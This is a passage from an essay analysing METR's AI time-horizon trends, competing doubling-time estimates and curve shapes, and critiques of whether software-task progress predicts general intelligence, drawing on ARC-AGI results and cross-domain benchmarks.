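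The start of the fitting window makes a bigger difference. METR's original doubling time of seven months covered models from 2019 to early 2025. By August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had measured a faster pace for that year's models in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it got three quite different doubling times from one chart by starting the fit in different years. The latest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, is 3.6 months.

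| Published | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
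| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | latest estimate | 3.6 months |

Some of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the larger suite is better, but comparing the seven-month doubling time on the old suite with the four-month one on the new suite overstates how much progress has accelerated. In March 2026, METR also fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had made strong models look better and weak ones worse. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the true doubling times are slightly longer than the ones METR published in January.

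A long window includes GPT-2, which had a horizon of about a second and was trained very differently from recent models. A short window leaves out the old methods but contains few models, so a single jump can look like a faster trend. Greenblatt suspected that this had happened with OpenAI's o3, and that progress since then was closer to the historical rate. Later models are evidence against this, at least at 50% success. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon on the larger suite rose from about two hours to 12, doubling every 3.8 months. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, which would mean a doubling every 5.3 months.

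Requiring 80% success instead of 50% mostly moves the forecast date later. METR finds that the two trends have similar slopes, but Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about three and a half doublings below its 50% horizon. The 80% threshold therefore adds about two years to the forecast if horizons double every seven months, or about one year if they double every 3.6 months.

The slopes may have diverged recently, though. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early-2026 forum post, noted that 80% horizons barely grew for a while after GPT-4, rose quickly when companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to about their earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was right on the line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter thought this suggested that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons, and the post's author wanted more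 data before calling it a trend.

### A worked projection

With a constant doubling time of d months, the time until the horizon reaches a target is

months = d · log₂(target / starting horizon)

The target here is a working month of 167 hours. The starting point is about 16 hours, METR's March 2026 estimate of the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach it in 24 months, in March 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take 12 months, until March 2027.

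METR's interval for the starting point ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and 16 hours was already the limit of what its tasks could measure reliably. The ends of the interval give very different dates:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | September 2028 | late June 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2028 | March 2027 |
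| 55 hours | 1.6 | February 2027 | September 2026 |

The earliest of these dates has already passed. The corners of the table aren't equally likely, because the starting point and the doubling time are connected. If the true horizon in March was 55 hours, for example, recent growth was faster than in METR's central estimates, and a seven-month doubling time is harder to defend.

For a target this close, uncertainty about today's horizon matters at least as much as the doubling time. Going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes 2.7 doublings, or 19 months at the slow pace and 10 at the fast one. That difference is the same for any target, while the effect of the doubling time grows as the target gets more distant. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in April 2030 at the slow pace and April 2028 at the fast one.

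The original study also projected when time horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours). In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa gave the projected date as 2030 and called that date and the long-run slope the study's most important numbers. By March 2026, horizons had risen well above the old trend line, so the same slope now gives a date about two years earlier. A forecast that keeps the seven-month doubling time but starts from the latest model therefore already includes part of the acceleration.

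### What shape of curve to draw

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. METR chose this curve because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, but rejected it because horizons had shown no sign of slowing. Until a slowdown begins, small changes in the data can greatly shift the level at which a logistic curve flattens. That's a good reason not to trust a ceiling estimated from the data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

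One argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is that an AI able to do any job a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. An exponential never reaches infinity, so to get there from 16 hours by any date, the horizon would have to grow faster than an exponential at some point. Kwa calls this a good argument. It also seems plausible that later doublings are easier, because someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one without learning much new.

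Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the total is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would become infinite in July 2029. An infinite horizon would mean that the length of a task no longer limited the AI, not that the AI was infinitely capable.

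The date depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. At 5% the horizon becomes infinite in November 2032, and at 15% in about June 2028. Yet the two curves reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours) within about six weeks of each other, far too close to distinguish with METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what it should be.

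Jonas Moss tested how much METR's data can say about the shape. Moss estimated a difficulty for every task and an ability for every model, and then fitted four curves to ability over time using the larger suite, up to GPT-5.2. The four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart:

| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
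| Quadratic, which speeds up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

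Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models and found much the same result, apart from a kink around the first half of 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss prefers to leave the older models out, which seems reasonable for a forecast but removes the data that could best distinguish between the curves.

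Moss's dates look late next to the worked projection, probably mainly because Moss uses a longer month. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, reaching a 167-hour month in September 2028 would imply a horizon of under an hour at the end of 2025, but the best models were then at about five hours. The figures make sense if Moss means a calendar month of about 730 hours. A calendar month is 2.1 doublings longer than METR's 167-hour month, which makes the forecast nine months later.

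Changing the measure can also produce a steeper curve. The human-relative horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. If that trend continued, it would reach human level in 2026 or 2027. The data on human failures are poor, so this result adds little to the case for acceleration.

The word "exponential" can mislead because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), progress looks like a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). By their conversion, the same gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of 4.1 months. They extended the line to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30). Neither scale clearly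 has the equal units that Lewis asks for, so neither can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially".

### What drives the trend

The data can't show which shape the trend has, so a forecaster has to consider why horizons grow. They grow because companies use more computing power, find better algorithms and change how they train their models. Ho and colleagues warn that their own straight line leaves out these causes, any of which could slow down.

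Computing power is the easiest to predict because companies order chips and build data centres years in advance. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. If compute is the main cause of the growth in time horizons, that growth should slow around 2030, when keeping up the pace would cost trillions of dollars. For this reason, some people at AI companies used to expect AGI either during the current build-up or much later, with less chance of it arriving in between.

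But in 2024 and 2025 horizons grew about tenfold a year without a matching increase in the growth of compute. Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation. It works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. The analysis found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the test and could have missed a change.

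Early in 2026 there was a good argument that this boost would not last. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training compute, using ten times as much of it raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with a return to seven-month doublings. It also considered a similar argument from Toby Ord, who attributed much of the recent progress to letting models use more computation on each answer, which also gets expensive. The post allowed that progress could instead speed up if AI became useful enough to accelerate research at the companies that build it.

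So far, the opposite outcome looks closer to what happened. The 3.6-month figure that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 is far below seven months. Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

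The evidence for this concerns a single company and is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the published version. The slowdown could still come in 2027, and the argument about the cost of reinforcement learning still holds, but it left out the possibility that another cause could take over before the first one ran out.

Better algorithms may have been the largest cause of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year, while training compute grew three- to fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* takes the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 as a sign that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, since companies found a new way of training that used only a fraction of the compute.

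If so, a shortage of chips for ever-larger training runs would slow the trend less than a forecast based on compute alone implies. The shortage could still slow it indirectly, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A trend that depends on algorithms is also harder to forecast, because nobody can count the algorithms researchers will have found by 2028 the way analysts can count the data centres that will open that year.

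### Whether to trust a long straight line

One reason to trust the seven-month doubling trend is that more sophisticated forecasts have often done worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In August, a reader pointed out in a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. The seven-month trend was much more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in February 2025, so the trend gives 37 minutes for November. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that month, was 42 minutes.

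The trend line was less accurate at 50% success. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour gives about two and a half hours by November, but Opus 4.5 reached more than five. That estimate was too low by about one doubling, still a smaller error than that of the *AI 2027* curve, which was too high by two and a half doublings.

Greenblatt describes a similar case from before 2025, when there were fairly convincing arguments that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would cause very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Companies did scale up both, but GPT-5 reached a horizon of only a little over two hours. A long trend already includes many earlier breakthroughs, so the next one may just keep progress on trend.

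Extrapolating the trend can also underestimate progress, even when the forecaster allows for some acceleration. In January 2026 Cotra used the 2019–2025 trend to forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AIs would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

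Critics who look at work inside the companies think the extrapolations overestimate the pace of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart suggest. A trend measured over five months is less reliable than a longer one, but forecasts about real research should account for it because it was measured on such work.

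A trend can also continue as predicted without producing the result people expected. A comment in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* gives the example of Cyc, a project to build a general intelligence by having people write down facts and rules, called assertions, for a computer. After about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, Cyc contained 30 million assertions. The number doubled roughly every six years, and on that trend it would pass 100 million in 2032, the point at which Cyc was supposed to know as much as a typical person. The commenter thought the project was doomed anyway, because no number of assertions would give it the algorithms of a general intelligence.

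METR's time horizon is much better evidence of ability than Cyc's chart, because it is based on tasks that AIs have completed rather than on what Cyc's staff had put in. But a longer horizon on METR's mostly technical tasks brings AGI closer only if the same improvements also help with the rest of what people do.

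## Whether progress in one ability is progress towards general intelligence

Someone who reads a date for AGI off a chart of software tasks is relying on an argument with three premises:

- The ability on the chart really is improving.
- Whatever improves it also improves the other abilities that AGI needs.
- Those causes will keep working until the other abilities are good enough as well.

If all three premises are true, the chart can be used to track progress towards general intelligence, even though nobody can define it exactly. Similarly, a doctor can follow a child's growth by measuring only height, because whatever lengthens the legs also lengthens the arms. Critics of the inference deny different premises, so evidence against one critic's objection may be irrelevant to another's.

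### The first-step fallacy

The oldest objection is that a method's early success is weak evidence that it can reach the final goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the opposite assumption the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades accusing AI researchers of it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who see themselves as "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so that even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

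In the comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, the monkey does get higher, just as the ability does improve. The objection is to assuming that whatever caused the progress so far will keep producing it. Climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and the heights the monkey has already reached don't show how tall the tree is.

Dreyfus had plenty of examples when he first made this argument in 1965. Machine translation researchers had quickly built a word-by-word dictionary, but then failed to solve the main problems despite about $16 million from US agencies. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

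Dreyfus also denied that different abilities have the same causes. He expected computers to do well where the rules are explicit, as in logic or checkers, and to fail where meaning depends on context, as in ordinary language. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) singled out for ridicule the argument that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong.

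Dreyfus's classification of what computers could do has not held up well. He put translating natural language among the tasks that digital computers could not handle at all, but by 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. He was arguably right, though, about the limits of 1960s methods. Researchers reached today's language models by switching from writing rules to neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Dreyfus had allowed that a very different kind of machine might succeed, though he didn't expect it to be a digital computer. So a field can keep advancing after one method stops producing progress by switching to another, and the old method's trend could not have been used to predict when that would happen.

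### Narrow and general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people hailed as first steps towards general intelligence. She thinks such systems lack common sense, the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people that infants may be born with.

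A system can get better at a task by learning shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A shortcut for one task does not help with the next, so progress in different abilities need not share a cause. Mitchell adds that researchers mislead themselves by naming tests after the ability they hope to measure. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names, and journalists wrote headlines announcing that computers could read better than people.

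Nobody built today's general models out of Deep Blue's chess search or Watson's question-answering methods, so those two of her examples look like climbing a tree in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy. GPT-5 and its rivals, however, build directly on the methods behind GPT-3, her third example. Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was a guess in 2020, but it looks like a much better guess now. The cases differ in whether later, broader systems reused what caused the early success, which is hard to know when the success is new.

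### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that the senses and movement evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how hard these tasks are.

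If Moravec is right, the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. This is a problem for the time horizon, which ranks tasks by how long they take people. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. This was in effect a time horizon of one second, nine years before METR published its own. Mitchell objects that a second of human perception can contain an enormous amount of unconscious work.

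METR avoids most of this problem by using software tasks, but its trend then covers only the kind of work for which human time is most likely to be a sensible measure. How much that matters depends on what is being forecast. An Automated Coder needs no body, but AI could take years longer than the software trend suggests to meet a definition of AGI that includes assembling a model Ferrari.

The paradox is about the order in which machines gain abilities, and it gives no reason to think they will never gain the later ones. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, and within two years chatbots were doing it fluently.

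### Whether task length measures anything

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) disputes the premise that a single ability is improving. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war are hard in such different ways that we can't compare their difficulty by how long they take. Describing Isaac Newton as a man with an unusually long time horizon doesn't seem helpful either.

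The essay also argues that performance on METR's tasks doesn't have the same causes as the abilities that would transform the world. It compares the extrapolation to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. This comparison is harsher than the one with the monkey in the tree, because canoeing makes no progress towards the moon.

Commenters had two good replies. One was that AIs may have different limits from people. Working memory explains a lot of the variation in human ability, but differences in it might hardly matter among aliens with vastly more of it. A measure that is useless for ranking scientists might therefore still be useful for ranking AIs. Another commenter compared METR's trend with scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls predictably as training grows. Nobody had a first-principles reason to expect lower error to bring better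 performance on such a wide range of tasks, but it did. The essay grants that a measure can predict without being well understood. Raven's Matrices, a test made of pattern puzzles, correlates usefully with abilities that look nothing like it.

These replies support the trend more strongly than any date forecast from it. A commenter who tallied the evidence, including METR's later work in other fields, became slightly more confident that horizons are predictive and that they double within months in many domains. But the commenter thought the results showed "approximately nothing" about how well AIs would perform, at a given time, on the abilities the commenter was worried about.

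### Skills and the ability to acquire them

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most tests measure the wrong thing, because intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill its output. With enough training data, a company can make a system skilled at almost any task. A rising line on a chart of skills would then reflect that training, and intelligence might not have changed.

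The November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares how quickly AI and people learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II* after the equivalent of 60,000 years of playing against itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. Human opponents also keep learning, so they can find a fixed program's weaknesses and start beating it. The essay concludes that a large set of fixed skills is not general intelligence, because real work keeps changing. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000.

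Chollet's objection comes with a test, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles that people find easy and that memorised knowledge shouldn't help with. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays small games without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the AI makes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, specified in advance that to win, an AI must match human efficiency, on average, on private games it has never seen.

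Scores on both tests have risen very fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 competition score in 2025 was 24%. A year later it was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). When ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the benchmarks, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. In July the best score the foundation had verified was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table's September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its December figures are from Faisal.

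| ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Best score, standard setup | Best score when the model keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.26% | |
| July | 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | |
| September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, which allows a fair comparison between companies. The other setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The second seems fairer for judging what AI can do, since human players remember their thoughts between moves. The September version of Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

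It has therefore become hard to argue that AI can't learn something new from a little experience. The essay's other challenge was to explain why language models had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. But within eight months, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

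Chollet's distinction still holds in a narrower form. Counting moves leaves out what a model learned before its first move and the computation it uses while playing. Astra's near-perfect run cost about $19,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Anyone who counts 60,000 years of practice against AlphaStar should presumably count Astra's training against it too. This is disputed, because people also start with a long evolutionary history that nobody counts against them. For forecasting what AI will be able to do, how much training a model needed matters less than whether the finished model can learn a new job, and the games are good evidence about that.

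But a game is over quickly, while a new employee goes on learning for months. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Current agents get around this partly by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that record confirmed rules, discarded guesses and reusable scripts in files. They reached 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. It isn't clear how far notes can replace learning when the job lasts a year.

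An ARC score may also show less than the benchmark's name suggests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the benchmark could be measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a puzzle solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. Faisal mentions a tiny model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69%. Neither program is a candidate for general intelligence. High scores from general-purpose models mean more because those models can also do many other things.

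### The general factor

The main evidence for the inference is that scores on different tests rise together. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and a single number, the general factor or *g*, summarises much of the differences between people's scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar idea to AI models, giving each model a single number. Ho and colleagues checked how well this number predicted scores on individual benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The ECI also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, so combining several different tests evidently captures something that a single test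 misses.

A common factor among AI models can come from a much duller source than general intelligence, though. The models in the sample span several years, and over those years companies increased computing power, data and spending all at once. Any two abilities that improved during that time will be correlated. Suppose each ability is the sum of a shared trend, with a standard deviation of 3 across all the models, and an independent quirk, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two abilities is then

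9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

If two abilities are correlated only because both improve over time, the correlation would be zero among models released in the same month. Skill at one would predict skill at the other only by indicating roughly when the model was built. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age.

This alone doesn't ruin the forecast. The inference requires a shared cause, such as growth in scale, and one ability will track the rest as long as companies scale everything together. But if a company puts most of its effort into training for software, software ability will improve faster than the rest and the old correlation will no longer hold. The uneven results of Claude and Gemini models in Ho and colleagues' data are an early sign of such specialisation. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were worse than useless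 for predicting time horizons, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software. That may be noise, since few models had results on both, but it is a reason not to forecast from one benchmark.

The choice of benchmarks is also a problem. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that people build tests for problems whose solutions they can already recognise, and that companies can train on those same problems. If so, a factor extracted from 38 benchmarks would reflect only testable ability. The factor could be real and still leave out the abilities needed to run a negotiation or to notice that a research question is the wrong one. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the factor look more solid without covering those abilities.

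### Shared training methods

A stronger argument for shared causes comes from how companies improve models. Training a larger model on more text improves its knowledge of facts, its command of languages and its reasoning together, because all three help it predict the next word. The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed, since Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

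Programming skill has helped models learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened, and plan their moves inside it. With no change to the models, Claude models scored 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. Frieder also used coding agents. A trend in programming ability may therefore be less narrow than it looks. However, people designed the surrounding software for this type of game, and Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

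An apparent gap between a model's abilities can partly reflect how the model was tested. In July, OpenAI staff were puzzled that a model able to solve open mathematical problems did so badly at simple puzzle games. When they let the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories, its score tripled. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six. The original score was therefore not proof that mathematical ability doesn't carry over to other tasks.

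### Reaching the rest through AI research

A forecaster can also drop the claim that one ability represents all the others. In this version of the argument, an AI needs to be good only at AI research, because it can then discover methods for producing the abilities it lacks. This is why the AI Futures Project forecasts dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it is the best reason for focusing on software tasks.

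The argument relies on two other assumptions instead of shared causes. One is that progress on software tasks leads to the ability to do research. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that "software engineering" covers everything from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Nobody knows how far a given improvement moves AI from the first towards the second. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes the stronger claim that research changes too constantly for a system that can't adapt on little data. That argument is weaker now that AIs have learned new games in fewer moves than people and proved famous conjectures. But research also involves choosing promising experiments, which takes judgement that is much harder to test or train than the ability to write proofs, because proofs can be checked.

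The other assumption is that research can supply whatever abilities are missing. The same essay notes that almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, because of privacy, and that important negotiations happen in private. A research staff of AIs would have to learn such work from very few examples, or collect the data only as fast as people do the work. This objection is strong if AGI is defined as covering nearly every job, but it hardly affects a forecast of automated AI research.

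### What evidence would separate the views

Further growth on METR's chart won't settle the dispute, because almost everyone expects some and most of the critics accept that the measured skills are improving. Other observations would be more useful:

- **Models of the same age and size.** If the better programmers among them are also better at unrelated tasks, the general factor is more than a by-product of growing scale. If the correlation vanishes, one ability can represent the others only while companies keep improving everything together.
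- **Training on one field alone.** A company could give two copies of a model the same general training, add reinforcement learning in programming to one of them, and test both on law, images and planning. This would measure shared causes directly, without the confusion of comparing models from different years.
- **New tests that nobody has trained for.** ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, Faisal reports, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. High scores from models that already exist would favour the inference. Scores near zero that rise only after companies train for the test would favour Mitchell and Chollet, though a short delay would still let a forecaster use the software trend with a correction. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 can't decide this, since better general ability and practice on similar games would both produce it.
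- **Months in the same job.** If an AI's mistakes become rarer over half a year, as a new employee's do, the complaint about frozen skills loses most of its remaining force.

Dreyfus's objection is the hardest to test in advance, because researchers learn how far an approach can go only when they are near its limit. The closest thing to an early warning would be a trend that flattens while spending on computing power and research continues to grow.

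## Testing the trend against other tasks and real work

One way to test whether a trend is general is to measure it on other tasks, checking whether longer tasks are still harder for AI, how long the horizon is, and how fast it is growing. If the horizon is shorter but grows at the same rate, AI reaches each forecast milestone late by the same amount. Slower growth is a much bigger problem for the forecast because the delay increases with each later milestone. If task length has little to do with difficulty, the horizon isn't worth calculating.

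### Nearby and distant benchmarks

METR made the first check of the trend within its own task suite. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. AIs did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. Another comparison uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. In early 2026, estimated time horizons on WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's and doubled about every five months.

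In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's follow-up to the original study, Kwa and Cheng (2025) extended the analysis to nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, programming, computer use, video, robotics and self-driving. They found or estimated how long the tasks take people. In mathematics, science and programming, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months, so METR's software tasks were not unusual.

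When models operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because they perceived the screen poorly. But these horizons grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Physical work can be even harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real room.

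METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The short horizons for clicking and making coffee hardly matter for forecasting an Automated Coder, since a coding agent can work through text commands. But clicking matters a good deal if AGI is defined by remote jobs, because many of those jobs involve software built for people with a mouse. A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind coding.

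### When length stops predicting success

Kwa and Cheng also found that the time horizon made little sense for video understanding. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but they did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones. A person has to watch the whole hour to answer a question, even if the answer depends on a single scene. The time a person takes therefore reflects the length of the video, which may not be what makes the question hard for a model.

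SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should be a decent guide to how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate.

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) by Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critics of time horizons outside software. Mertens and colleagues tested AIs on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and people who do those jobs gave more than 17,000 ratings of the results. The AIs' success rate fell only slightly as tasks took people longer. On tasks that take people three to four hours, AIs succeeded about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

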